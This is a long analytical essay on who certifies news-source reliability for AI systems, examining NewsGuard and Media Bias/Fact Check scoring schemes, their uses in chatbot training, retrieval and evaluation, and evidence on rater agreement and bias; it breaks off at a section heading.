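# Who should certify source reliability for AI systems, and with what legitimacy

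## What source ratings are and how AI systems use them

A source rating is a score or label for the reliability of a whole publisher or website. Advertisers buy ratings to keep their ads away from sites that might embarrass them, browser makers show them beside links, and researchers use them to study what people read. Since 2023, at least one rating firm has also offered them to companies that build AI chatbots. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on large amounts of existing text, much of it from the open web. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer. The web contains careful reporting, hoaxes and state propaganda, so somebody has to decide how much weight to give each source, even if they decide to weight them all equally.

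A certifier is any body whose judgement of reliability others rely on, such as a firm, a professional network, a state, a crowd of volunteers or the AI developer itself. Who should certify sources, and with what legitimacy, depends partly on where the judgement enters an AI system and on who can tell that the system uses it.

Most of the public evidence concerns one company, NewsGuard. The journalist Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz, a former publisher of the Wall Street Journal, founded it in 2018. Its staff score publishers from 0 to 100 on nine criteria of journalistic practice. The company has rated more than 35,000 publishers and earns money from subscriptions and from licensing its data, according to *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, a 2026 ruling by Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in a dispute with NewsGuard.

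### Ratings, fact-checks, certificates and accreditation

A source rating judges everything a site publishes, taken together. *Can journalists teach AI to tell the truth?* (Smith, 2023) reports that NewsGuard gave Fox News's website 69.5 out of 100 and MSNBC's 57. A fact-check gives a verdict on one claim, with the evidence for that verdict. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rates politicians' statements on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". A process certificate records an audit of how a publisher works, for instance whether it corrects errors and discloses its owners, but does not assess whether its stories are true. The Journalism Trust Initiative, which Reporters Without Borders launched, certifies newsrooms in this way. Accreditation applies to the fact-checkers themselves. The International Fact-Checking Network, part of the Poynter Institute in Florida,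 assesses fact-checking organisations against a published code of principles.

A source rating doesn't show whether a particular story is true, since even a publisher with a score of 95 can print a false one. A fact-check can help, but only with claims that someone has checked. Alongside its ratings, NewsGuard licenses a catalogue of false claims with rebuttals, which it first called Misinformation Fingerprints and now calls False Claim Fingerprints. A statement that a chatbot "uses NewsGuard data" can therefore refer to the ratings, the catalogue or both.

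### Training text

Source ratings can first affect an AI system when developers select the text a model learns from. Developers already discard much of the text they collect and sample the rest unevenly. Suppose a site supplies a share *p* of the collected text and the developer gives it a weight *w*. A source rating would be one way to set *w*. The site's share of the text used for training is then *w* × *p*, divided by the sum of the same product over all sites. A weight of zero removes the site. If a site supplies 2 percent of the collected text and has a weight of one half, while every other site has a weight of one, it ends up with about 1 percent of the training text.

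The resulting model has been trained on fewer examples of the down-weighted site's claims and phrasing, but it contains no list of good and bad publishers. Only the developer can see the weights assigned to sites, and even the developer would struggle to trace a particular answer back to them.

Developers can weight some content without judging whether its source is reliable. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a misinformation researcher at Esade Business School, told Fortune (2026) that developers could avoid treating thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent sources. Brill has said that the Pravda network, a Russian operation of more than 200 websites, published about 18,000 articles on average for each false claim it pushed. If those articles are near-copies, a developer can count them as one without rating the publisher. Reworded copies are harder to handle because someone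 has to judge what counts as the same narrative.

On its sales page *Detox Your AI*, NewsGuard offers ratings of 35,000 sources for use in both model training and search. No developer has publicly confirmed using them for training.

### Graded answers

After a model has learned from raw text, developers train it further on answers graded by people or other programs. In 2023, an anonymous OpenAI safety engineer told Smith that graders had scored responses on how convincing and accurate they sounded, so a grader who did not know the answer might reward a false one. OpenAI was considering giving graders better tools for checking answers.

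Source ratings could be used to grade a model's answers during training. The grader looks up the site behind an answer and marks the answer down if the site has a poor rating. Training then shifts the model toward the kind of answer that earned good marks. The model learns a tendency that may extend to sites nobody has rated. The developer and the graders know that this tendency came from the ratings, but users see only the resulting answers.

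On February 15, 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, NewsGuard (2023) announced "NewsGuard for AI", a machine-readable package of its ratings and its catalogue of false claims. The announcement recommended the package for "supervised learning", which means training a model on examples paired with the desired output. Matt Skibinski, the company's chief operating officer, disowned the idea in June 2026. "I don't think we understood AI model training very well then," he said in the Washington Free Beacon's *A Media Watchdog Released An AI ‘Fact-Checker’*, adding that he did not see how the data would be useful for training.

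### Retrieval

In retrieval, a search engine finds and ranks pages, the system passes the top few to the model, and the model writes an answer from them. A rating can raise or lower a page's rank, exclude its publisher, or be attached to the page as a note that the model may repeat to the user. Retrieval responds to new ratings faster than the other entry points because the model itself doesn't have to change, so a score that changes today can alter answers tomorrow.

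Microsoft is the best-documented case. Microsoft (2023) described its new AI search as "grounded" in web results, meaning that the answer builds on pages that rank highly. A company spokesman told Smith that NewsGuard was one "important signal" in Bing's ranking and that Bing Chat "inherits the NewsGuard data as part of the grounding technique". The ratings reached the chatbot through the search engine, so nobody needed to add them separately. NewsGuard's executives said Microsoft had not told them exactly how it used their work.

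Users could sometimes see the rating. When Crovitz typed "NATO soldiers fighting in Ukraine" into the new Bing in February 2023, the reply contrasted the BBC, which reported no such troops, with a site called "Euro News Weekly", which claimed there were some. The reply also included NewsGuard's ratings of the BBC as trustworthy and the other side's sources as unreliable. A user who read this could see that the judgement was NewsGuard's and discount it.

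Microsoft's *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2024), a filing under the European Union's disinformation code, lists NewsGuard, the Spanish news agency EFE and a "Global Democracy Index (GDI)", apparently the Global Disinformation Index, as partners that supplied early warnings of false narratives. Those warnings could inform what Microsoft calls defensive search, which means promoting or demoting a website, suppressing a suggested query, or occasionally intervening manually. The measures also applied to Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in Bing. In its March 2025 filing, Microsoft also described filters that keep "low authority" content out of AI answers, and reported that about 240,000 distinct queries from the European Economic Area had received defensive treatment in one reporting period.

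The filings do not show how much of this depends on outside raters. Microsoft (2026) reported that "trustworthiness indicators" from fact-checkers and research organisations help set a site's authority score in both AI features and ordinary search, but did not name the organisations in that passage. It also wrote that it could not readily say whether any single piece of shared information had led to an intervention.

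Exclusion lists are blunter than ratings. NewsGuard (2025) launched FAILSafe for AI in March 2025, after its own audit found leading chatbots repeating the Pravda network's claims 33 percent of the time. The service gives developers a constantly updated list of websites and accounts that take part in Russian, Chinese and Iranian influence operations, which they can exclude from retrieval. It also provides a feed of the narratives those operations spread.

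NewsGuard has since built a chatbot on the same principle, which it launched in June 2026 and extended to five European countries in September (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries*). The chatbot draws on about 12,000 sources and excludes publishers that promote provably false claims, are operated by hostile foreign states, or score below 60. It runs on a commercial language model that Skibinski declined to name. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet that disputes its NewsGuard rating, tested the chatbot and found that it confused a civil-rights lawyer with a sociologist who shares his surname. A source filter would not prevent that error, because the model can still misread the publishers it is allowed to use.

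Language models can follow the documents they are given very closely. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to reproduce PolitiFact's verdicts on more than 6,000 claims. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, standard models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 without outside documents. When given summaries of PolitiFact articles, the best model, GPT-4o, reached 0.90. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, which was also the correct answer, so the result mostly measures how closely a model follows documents somebody has chosen for it, which is what matters for the question of who should certify sources.

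NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian 'Infection'* (2025) describes adding two filters to a commercial model. One restricted the publishers the model could draw on. The other compared each question and answer with NewsGuard's catalogue of false claims and, when it found a match, gave the model NewsGuard's rebuttal. Across 30 prompts about Russian falsehoods, ten leading chatbots repeated the false claim 20 percent of the time, and the filtered model never did. NewsGuard drew the prompts from false claims it tracked, so the second filter already had the rebuttals. The test is decent evidence that matching against the catalogue works, but it doesn't show how the system handles a falsehood that no analyst has catalogued, where only the publisher filter could help.

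### Evaluation

Researchers also use ratings to evaluate finished systems. They usually collect the links a chatbot cites, look up the score of each link's website, and compare systems on the results. DeVerna and colleagues did this with a March 2025 copy of NewsGuard's database. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2026) compared four assistants on 100 claims, measuring how credible their sources were and how well their answers matched those sources. Journalists have used the false-claim catalogue in a similar way. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian narratives, and NPR judged the replies against NewsGuard's fact-check documents.

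A test does not change the AI system it measures, but the developer may later adjust the system to score better. A rater's judgements can therefore influence a company that never bought a licence. Scholars and reporters publish the standards they use in their tests, whereas commissioned tests can be private. *How AI Companies Can Use NewsGuard Trust Data* (McCoole, 2023) described "Misinformation Risk Audits" that deliver confidential findings to the developer. NewsGuard therefore sells data meant to reduce misinformation in chatbots, sells private tests for that misinformation, and publishes regular audits of how badly chatbots perform without its data. The published audits may be sound, but a developer's good score in them partly measures agreement with NewsGuard.

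### Who has bought the ratings

Microsoft is the only AI company that has publicly confirmed using the source ratings. NewsGuard stated that Microsoft held a licence for both the ratings and the false-claim catalogue, and NewsGuard (2024) advertised that the data could "inform" Copilot's output. The Daily Wire's *Microsoft Told Ted Cruz It Had Nothing To Do With NewsGuard* quotes a Microsoft spokesman as saying in late 2025 that the company "did not renew our contract with NewsGuard". The Daily Wire has a grievance about its poor NewsGuard rating, but the statement is Microsoft's.

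Skibinski gave a narrower account in 2026. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models*, he wrote that the AI industry had used NewsGuard's data only through FAILSafe. A few days later he told the same outlet that no AI company had licensed the ratings of domestic news sites, and that "the only thing we've ever sold" was the exclusion of state media. This is hard to reconcile with the Microsoft licence. Perhaps he counts Microsoft as a search-engine customer whose chatbot received the ratings indirectly, which would fit the spokesman's description in 2023. Or he may have been describing the business after Microsoft left, although "ever" would normally include the earlier period.

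Anthropic and Microsoft told the Free Beacon that they do not use NewsGuard data to train their models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not reply. NewsGuard does not disclose its clients, so the buyers of FAILSafe are unknown. When the FTC demanded customer names, the company listed their possible disclosure as one of the investigation's harms. Microsoft has not published how much weight Bing gave NewsGuard's scores while it had them.

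Without that information, critics have relied on inference. The Free Beacon argued that a model trained on the ratings would treat many American outlets as less reliable than Chinese propaganda, because NewsGuard gave the state-owned China Daily 44.5 and the conservative outlet Newsmax 20. NewsGuard did give those scores, but the conclusion holds only if a developer trains on them, which nobody has shown, and uses them as a sliding scale. A cut-off at 60, like the one in NewsGuard's chatbot, would exclude both outlets. A list limited to hostile states' media, which Skibinski says is the only product AI companies have bought, could exclude China Daily but would not affect Newsmax. The critics have stronger evidence about retrieval, where Microsoft confirmed that the ratings influenced which pages ranked well and that this also affected its chatbot.

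### What the user sees

NewsGuard designed its ratings as labels that readers could consult or ignore, with a score beside each link and a page explaining the score. Few people now seek out the ratings themselves. Crovitz told RNZ (2023), New Zealand's public broadcaster, that more than 90 percent of people with access to the ratings had it through an intermediary such as Microsoft. The intermediary still shows the label in a browser, but in a chatbot it may show only the answer.

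In Chatham House's *ChatGPT has opened a new front in the fake news wars* (2023), a former head of a BBC-led alliance against disinformation complained that ChatGPT's readers could not tell whether the source of a reply was the BBC, QAnon or a Russian bot. Chatbots that search the web now commonly cite their sources, and since May 2026 NewsGuard (2026) has offered a browser extension that shows its score next to each source that ChatGPT or Gemini cites. But a site that was filtered out, or pushed down the ranking by a low authority score, gets no citation and therefore no NewsGuard score, and the user has no sign that it was ever a candidate.

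## Reliability: what the ratings measure and how far raters agree

If a developer leaves out every site that scores below 60, the effect depends on what the score measures. A "reliable" publisher could be one whose stories are mostly true, or one whose practices ought to keep errors down, such as naming its sources and correcting its mistakes. The two usually go together. Nobody can check everything a newspaper prints, so rating firms combine both in their scores, with a good deal of weight on the practices, which are easier to see.

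### NewsGuard's nine criteria

NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, sets out nine criteria worth 100 points. Five, worth 75 points, come under "credibility" and four, worth 25, under "transparency". An analyst marks each one pass or fail. If a criterion doesn't apply, for instance because a site carries no advertising, the site gets the points anyway. NewsGuard calls a site "Generally Credible" at 75 or above, "Credible with Exceptions" from 60 to 74, and unreliable below 60. Below 40, it advises "maximum caution".

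The Millbrook Courier is an invented local news site. Its reporting is accurate, but it has published no corrections for years, and its news stories reflect the editor's politics without any disclosure of the paper's viewpoint. It names its owner only in the terms of service, puts disclosures at the very bottom of sponsored articles, and identifies reporters by their initials. Then a new owner fixes all of these problems and starts publishing false stories about health. The table shows the Courier's scores before and after the sale.

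| Criterion | Points | Accurate but careless | Tidy but often false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | 10 | 10 |
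| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Names its content creators | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | **100** | **55** | **60** |

The accurate Courier is rated unreliable, while the false one barely passes. The false one loses 22 points for failing the first criterion and another 18 for failing the second, because NewsGuard lists failure on the first as a possible reason for failing the second.

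The last column is generous, though, because NewsGuard can also fail a site on corrections for leaving significant falsehoods standing, and a site that runs false stories will usually put false headlines on them. Without those points, the second Courier drops to 37.5. A site can therefore lose 62.5 points for false reporting, even though only 22 are for accuracy itself. The remaining 37.5 are for handling opinion and for disclosure, and don't depend on whether the stories are true. NewsGuard's own chatbot doesn't rely on the total alone either.

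Oddly, a site fails NewsGuard's corrections rule if NewsGuard can't find roughly one published correction a year, even if nobody has found an uncorrected error. The reasoning is presumably that every newsroom makes mistakes, which is a fair assumption for a national daily but less obviously so for a site with two reporters.

A pass or fail can also hide a close call. Nieman Lab reported that NewsGuard re-examined the Daily Mail's website after one of the paper's executives complained. NewsGuard decided that the site did not repeatedly publish clearly false content after all, and that the company had to weigh "a few arguably deceptive headlines" against the volume of stories on the site. "We made a mistake and have changed the rating," NewsGuard wrote. The criteria for false content and deceptive headlines now carry 32 points, nearly a third of the scale, and the decision depended partly on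 how many bad stories are too many for a publisher of that size.

### Media Bias/Fact Check's scheme

Many academic studies use Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that Dave Van Zandt owns and runs from North Carolina. It covers 9,850 active sources, according to Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data*. Under the scheme in Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology*, a reviewer gives a publisher four marks from 0 to 10, where 0 is best, and combines them:

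factual score = 0.40 × failed fact-checks + 0.25 × sourcing + 0.25 × transparency + 0.10 × one-sidedness

Suppose the accurate Courier has no failed fact-checks and gets 2 for sourcing, 4 for transparency and 3 for one-sidedness. Its score is 0 + 0.5 + 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.8, which falls in the "High" band for factual reporting. A separate credibility rating then gives it 3 points for that band, 2 for a mild political lean, none for its small audience and 1 for having existed for ten years. The total of 6 is just enough for "High Credibility", whereas NewsGuard would rate the site unreliable. If the Courier were only nine years old, the same journalism would get "Medium".

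Media Bias/Fact Check gives failed fact-checks more weight than NewsGuard gives direct accuracy, but its measure is crude. The mark is a raw count of uncorrected failures over five years, plus any misinformation the reviewers document themselves, capped at ten. A publisher with ten or more failures and perfect marks for everything else would score 4.0, which on the weights alone is "Mostly Factual". Large publishers also attract more checks. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, which merges many rating lists, found the BBC more than 100 times in its collection of checked links, partly because the BBC publishes so much, and therefore divided each site's tally by its traffic. Media Bias/Fact Check makes no such adjustment. The Courier may have a clean record only because no fact-checker has ever looked at it.

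In *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research*, Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) found the site in 372 papers, many of which called it an independent fact-checking organisation. Its own "About" page states that Van Zandt, who is not a journalist, makes all final editorial decisions. The rating bands differ in width without explanation ("High" covers 1.9 points of the factual scale and "Mostly Factual" 2.5), and the data that researchers download contain only the bands, not the underlying scores. Of the 32 most-cited papers, eight developed methods for detecting misinformation, so programs may now be reproducing Van Zandt's judgements under the label of misinformation detection.

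Their phrase "one person's hobby" is a little harsh, since the site says researchers, contractors and volunteers contribute to the reviews. But it also says that one editor makes the final decision and that it does not consider its ratings scientifically conclusive. Its methodology page now cites the count of 372 papers as a sign of how widely researchers use the site, but that passage does not mention what the study recommended.

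### China Daily and Newsmax

NewsGuard's scores of 44.5 for China Daily and 20 for Newsmax are a good test of what such scores mean. State Media Monitor's *China Daily* (2026) classifies the newspaper's publisher as a "vice-ministerial public institution". Newsmax runs a television network and a website.

Angermaier, Lasser and colleagues (2026) point out in *Friends as Sensors* that only certain totals can occur, because every criterion is pass or fail. The first two criteria, on false content and responsible reporting, are worth 22 and 18 points, and the rest are worth multiples of 2.5. China Daily can therefore have reached 44.5 only by passing the first, failing the second and collecting 22.5 points elsewhere, and Newsmax can have reached 20 only by failing both. Without the 22 points, China Daily would have 22.5 to Newsmax's 20. Almost all of the gap thus comes from the one criterion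 that deals directly with falsehood, rather than from better disclosure, which the Courier's case might have led one to expect.

NewsGuard told the Washington Free Beacon that China Daily had published misleading material, including denials of abuses against the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, but not often enough to fail, while Newsmax had published enough to fail. Skibinski said the company counts a claim as false only when clear evidence contradicts it. He conceded that some of China Daily's claims may be false but impossible to disprove, given China's "stranglehold over information", but said requiring evidence was still better than guessing.

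Counting a claim as false only when outsiders can disprove it is sensible for a single claim, but it rewards censorship when applied to a whole publisher. Suppose, with invented figures, that a newspaper in a country with heavy censorship makes a serious false claim in 10 of every 100 stories, and outsiders can disprove a fifth of them. A rater sees 2 false stories per hundred. A second newspaper, in a country with a free press, makes such claims in 4 of every 100 stories, and outsiders can disprove nine-tenths of them. The rater sees 3.6 and gives the second paper the lower rating, although it makes fewer false claims. One item NewsGuard held against Newsmax was an interview with a consultant who concluded from video that Renée Good had been driving straight at an immigration agent before her death in Minneapolis. The New York Times and the Washington Post had analysed the evidence and concluded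 otherwise. Reporters can rarely check claims about events in Xinjiang this way.

The volume of China Daily's output also matters. State Media Monitor counts 35 China Daily bureaus in China and 14 abroad, and a newsroom of that size can surround its propaganda with a great deal of unremarkable news. Under NewsGuard's rules, a government-owned outlet may "in some cases" fail the first criterion for uncritically repeating its owner's false claims, especially if it has no charter protecting its independence. NewsGuard evidently did not apply that rule here, though it could have led to a different result.

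In NewsGuard's defence, it doesn't recommend either site. It rates no Chinese state outlet as credible, as Crovitz wrote in *NewsGuard Response to Brendan Carr Letter* (2024), and both scores are below 60. The "more than twice as reliable" in the Free Beacon's headline summary comes from dividing one score by the other. That ratio is meaningless because the points are sums of weights that NewsGuard chose, and a site with 40 points does not have half the errors of a site with 20. Gene Hamilton of America First Legal, a conservative legal group, told the Free Beacon that it would be better not to rate Chinese outlets at all. A narrower version of that seems right. If a rater cannot check what a state publisher prints about its own government, it could withhold the 22 points and say so.

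Media Bias/Fact Check ranks the two outlets in the opposite order. Its *China Daily* entry gives "Low Credibility", while its *Newsmax* entry, updated in October 2026, gives "Medium". Under the current points, each would earn 1 for "Mixed" factual reporting, 2 for high traffic and 1 for age. Newsmax would get 1 more for being "Right", for a total of 5. China Daily would get nothing for being "Questionable" and lose 2 because the site puts China in its lowest category for freedom, for a total of 2. The order reverses because of who owns China Daily and where it is based. Many readers will find that sensible, but this ranking doesn't measure how many stories are false either.

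Ratings also change over time. Media Bias/Fact Check (2020) listed Newsmax as a "questionable source". According to its current entry, some of the network's unsupported claims, including some about the 2020 election, have since been corrected or now fall outside the five-year window. Newsmax settled with the voting-machine company Dominion for $67 million in 2025, and the entry classes the settlement as history that does not directly affect the factual score.

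### Six raters and one score

A pair of outlets can always be an exception. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared raters across thousands of sites. They gathered six sets of ratings:

- NewsGuard, with 8,178 sites
- Media Bias/Fact Check, with 3,216
- Ad Fontes Media, an American company whose analysts score articles, with 283
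- eight professional fact-checkers, who had scored 60 sites for trustworthiness
- a compilation of existing lists by Lasser and others, with 4,767
- the Iffy index, a list of 1,388 unreliable sites

The researchers put every rating on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the correlation between each pair of rating sets. A correlation of 1 means that two raters' scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means no linear relationship. The correlations ran from 0.32 to 0.86. That is substantial agreement for raters who use different criteria, though the lowest correlation is weak and some pairs have few sites in common (only 44 for NewsGuard and the fact-checkers).

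The team then built a single score for each of the 11,520 sites. Most raters had skipped most sites, so a machine-learning model first predicted the missing ratings from the available ones. Principal component analysis then combined each site's ratings into a weighted sum, *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*z*ₖ, where each *z* is one rating in standardised form. The method finds the weights that spread the sites' scores out as widely as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1 (otherwise larger weights would always widen the spread). If the ratings mostly rise and fall together from site to site, a single sum retains most of their information. This one retained 68 percent of the variance. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the scores are 1.00 for Reuters, 0.86 for the New York Times, 0.53 for Fox News, 0.29 for Newsmax and 0.00 for Natural News, a site known for health misinformation.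 The published version leaves out NewsGuard's ratings because the company does not allow others to publish aggregates that contain them. Lin and colleagues report that including them changes little.

Some of the agreement results from how the dataset was built. The Iffy index consists of sites to which Media Bias/Fact Check had given low credibility, so the two sources are hardly independent. Sites missing from the index received a 1, including whatdoesitmean.com, which the fact-checkers had scored at 0. Three of the six sources supplied several columns each, and some of these were the average or the minimum of other columns, which makes it easier for one sum to account for most of the table. The researchers made several filled-in versions of the data and kept the one with the highest average correlation. None of this affects the original correlations between, say, NewsGuard and Ad Fontes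 Media, but the 68 percent somewhat overstates how far the raters agree.

Raters also agree more about sources at the ends of the scale than about those in the middle. Every rater that scored Infowars put it near the bottom, but it is easy to tell Infowars from Reuters without a statistical method. Raters disagreed about Common Dreams, a progressive news site, which got 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check, 0.60 from Ad Fontes Media and 0.03 from the fact-checkers.

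### Why agreement is not accuracy

Lin and colleagues argue that agreement among raters with different methods suggests that the differences between sites are real. They also acknowledge that any bias common to all the raters would survive in the merged score. A small model shows how much that concession matters. Write a rater's score as *t* + *c* + *e*, where *t* is the site's true reliability, *c* is an error that all raters share and *e* is the rater's own error. If the three vary independently and the raters are equally noisy, the correlation between any two raters is

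(var *t* + var *c*) / (var *t* + var *c* + var *e*)

A correlation of 0.8 between raters could arise if the variance in their scores is 80 percent truth and 20 percent private error (*e*), or equally if it is 20 percent truth, 60 percent shared error (*c*) and 20 percent private error. Averaging more raters reduces *e* but not *c*.

The raters could plausibly share some errors. They tend to reward the habits of professional newsrooms, such as bylines and correction notices, and they draw on the same fact-checks. Media Bias/Fact Check relies mainly on members of the International Fact-Checking Network, which also supplied the eight fact-checkers in the study. If all the raters miss the same kind of falsehood, because it is in a language they don't read or because others in their profession believe it too, their scores will agree despite the error. Ratings by ordinary readers are one partial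 check on professional habits. A direct test would take random stories from many sites, remove the publishers' names, have specialists verify the claims and compare the error rates with the scores. This would be expensive, and Lin and colleagues did not attempt it.

Some merged scores also use other merged scores as inputs. The inputs to Science Feedback's consensus score include both Lin and colleagues' merged score and Media Bias/Fact Check, which is already part of Lin and colleagues' score. In *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection*, Keßler, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) trained a program to predict the merged score's categories from the links people share on Telegram. Their best model's predictions matched the raters' judgments 63 percent of the time.

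### Do fact-checkers agree with each other?

Source ratings rely on fact-checks, so disagreement among fact-checkers would carry over into the ratings. The evidence on how far fact-checkers agree is mixed. *FACTors* (2025) describes a comparison by Lim of 1,503 verdicts from PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker. Only 77 overlapped, and the two organisations agreed on 49 of those, or 64 percent. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) looked at Twitter posts to which users had attached several professional fact-checks and found that, on average, 97.9 percent of the verdicts matched the majority.

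The two figures measure different things. PolitiFact has six grades and the Post awards up to four "Pinocchios", so their ratings can differ slightly in many ways. The Twitter study used only two categories, misleading and not misleading. Users also tend to attach fact-checks to posts that look plainly false, and several users may have linked to the same article. Fact-checkers probably agree well on blatant falsehoods and much less on half-truths. Lim also found that the two organisations seldom examined the same claim. A publisher's record therefore depends heavily on which of its claims someone picked.

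In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued that fact-checkers choose claims without systematic sampling, treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact, and issue verdicts on predictions that nobody can yet check. They thought these practices reflected a naive belief that political facts are never open to interpretation. The communication scholar Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that Uscinski and Butler had generalised from hand-picked examples, and that the main American fact-checkers reached largely consistent verdicts when they examined the same claims.

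Amazeen's reply counts against the suggestion that verdicts are arbitrary, because arbitrary verdicts would not match. It counts less against the charge that fact-checkers share a mistaken approach, for the reason explained with the model above. It also doesn't solve the selection problem. A PolitiFact verdict can be well supported by evidence even though the number of such verdicts against a publisher is a poor estimate of how often that publisher is wrong. That number makes up 40 percent of a Media Bias/Fact Check factual score.

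### Where to draw the line

Most users of ratings sort the scores into categories, but they use different cutoffs. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed more than 366,000 citations by AI search systems and used Lin and colleagues' merged score to classify the news sites among them as "high-quality" (above 0.5) or "low-quality" (below 0.5). Keßler and colleagues used the same score but called everything from 0.33 to 0.66 "questionable". Fox News (0.53) and MSNBC (0.59) are therefore high-quality under Yang's cutoff but questionable under the other.

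Yang concluded that AI search systems rarely cite low-credibility sources. Raising the cut-off to 0.66 could only increase the share of citations classed as low-credibility, by an amount that depends on how often the systems cite sites scoring between the two cut-offs. Neither cut-off is wrong, because the merged score runs from the worst site in the collection (0) to the best (1) and has no natural midpoint.

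Studies also divide the original ratings differently. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* follows NewsGuard and treats every site below 60 as unreliable. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) counts sites at 30 or lower as low-credibility and those above 60 as mainstream, so China Daily, at 44.5, would fall in neither group. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) merges Media Bias/Fact Check's medium and low tiers into "low credibility", so Newsmax's "Medium" would become "low". Researchers also cannot carry a cut-off from one rater to another. Lin and colleagues found that 80 percent of the sites in the fact-checkers' set scored below 0.60, compared with 29 percent of those in Ad Fontes Media's.

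Researchers can easily address some of these problems. The study of navigational search ran its analysis with two raters so that the result wouldn't depend on one rater's definition. Researchers can also report findings at several cut-offs or keep the full scale. The problem is harder for developers because a retrieval system must either include a page or leave it out. Whether it includes a publisher that scores 59 or 61 depends more on the choice of cut-off than on the publisher's journalism.

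### From a publisher to a story

The ratings score whole sites, but a chatbot usually retrieves a single article. Lin and colleagues say that no site produces content of uniform quality, and that poor sites often republish good material from news agencies. Newsmax's news section, for example, carries many stories from Reuters and the Associated Press, often without substantial changes, according to Media Bias/Fact Check. A retrieval system that ranks by site score would rank a Reuters story on newsmax.com lower than the same text on reuters.com.

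The sample behind a score can also be small. Media Bias/Fact Check requires its reviewers to read at least ten headlines and five full stories, though they may read far more. If one story in ten on a site contained a serious error, there would be a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) that five stories chosen at random were all free of serious errors. Ad Fontes Media scores individual articles and shows, then combines those scores into a rating for the source. Its users can at least see what went into the average, but applying that average to a new article is still a prediction.

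An AI system can draw on a good article from a good publisher and still give a bad answer. Yang describes a study of Microsoft's Copilot before Taiwan's 2024 election, in which Brantner, Karlsson and Kuai found that it relied heavily on professional news outlets but misreported or misattributed many of their stories. Copilot would have scored well on an evaluation that rated only the sites it cited.

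### Sites without a rating

The problem is worse for sources that raters have not scored. NewsGuard now advertises ratings for more than 36,000 news sources, but its best-known coverage figure applies to only five countries. According to an older Microsoft page, the rated sites accounted for about 95 percent of the news people shared online in the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Italy. That figure does not measure coverage in Hindi or Swahili. Media Bias/Fact Check says its scheme remains "primarily tailored to the political landscape of the United States". Yang found quality scores for only 71.5 percent of the news sites that AI search systems cited, although the scored sites received 80.8 percent of the news citations.

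Science Feedback's project draws on many lists in other languages, from Slovakia to the Philippines, but a good number are short blacklists. The three Italian lists it uses contain 80, 53 and 233 sites, and every site on them gets a 0. A developer can use them to block known hoaxers in Italian, but not to tell a careful regional paper from a careless one.

NewsGuard's criteria also fit some countries badly. Sites whose reporters would face reprisals for signing their work lose the 5 points for naming content creators. The company admits this weakness and notes that an otherwise excellent site would score 95. Losing 5 points rarely matters, but the penalty is unfortunate because a state newspaper in such a country can keep 22 points under the same system when nobody is free to gather the evidence against it.

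A developer who uses ratings has to decide how to treat unrated sites. Accepting them lets in new propaganda sites, while excluding them removes small publishers and much of the journalism outside the major Western languages, without evidence that any of these sources are unreliable.

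## Bias: what the accusation against rating firms claims and how to test it

On average, NewsGuard gives right-leaning outlets lower scores than left-leaning ones. Researchers who use its data find this as consistently as its political opponents do. People disagree about why, and they use the word "bias" for three explanations that need different evidence.

One form of the accusation is unequal treatment, where analysts mark the same conduct more harshly at a conservative outlet than at a liberal one. Good evidence would be two outlets that did the same thing and got different marks, or marks that change when analysts can't see which outlet published a story.

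The accusation could also mean that the criteria themselves are slanted. Suppose conservative sites mix reporting with commentary more often than liberal sites do but get no more facts wrong. A rule that rewards keeping the two apart would lower their scores even if every analyst applied it impartially. The evidence for this kind of bias would be a gap between conservative and liberal sites' scores that comes mainly from criteria that don't predict factual errors.

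The scores may also differ because outlets on one side publish more falsehoods. To show that, someone has to count errors without relying on the rater's judgement.

All three explanations can be true at once. A firm could be unfair to a group of outlets that really is worse, in which case it is useful to estimate how many points each explanation accounts for.

### The critics' comparisons

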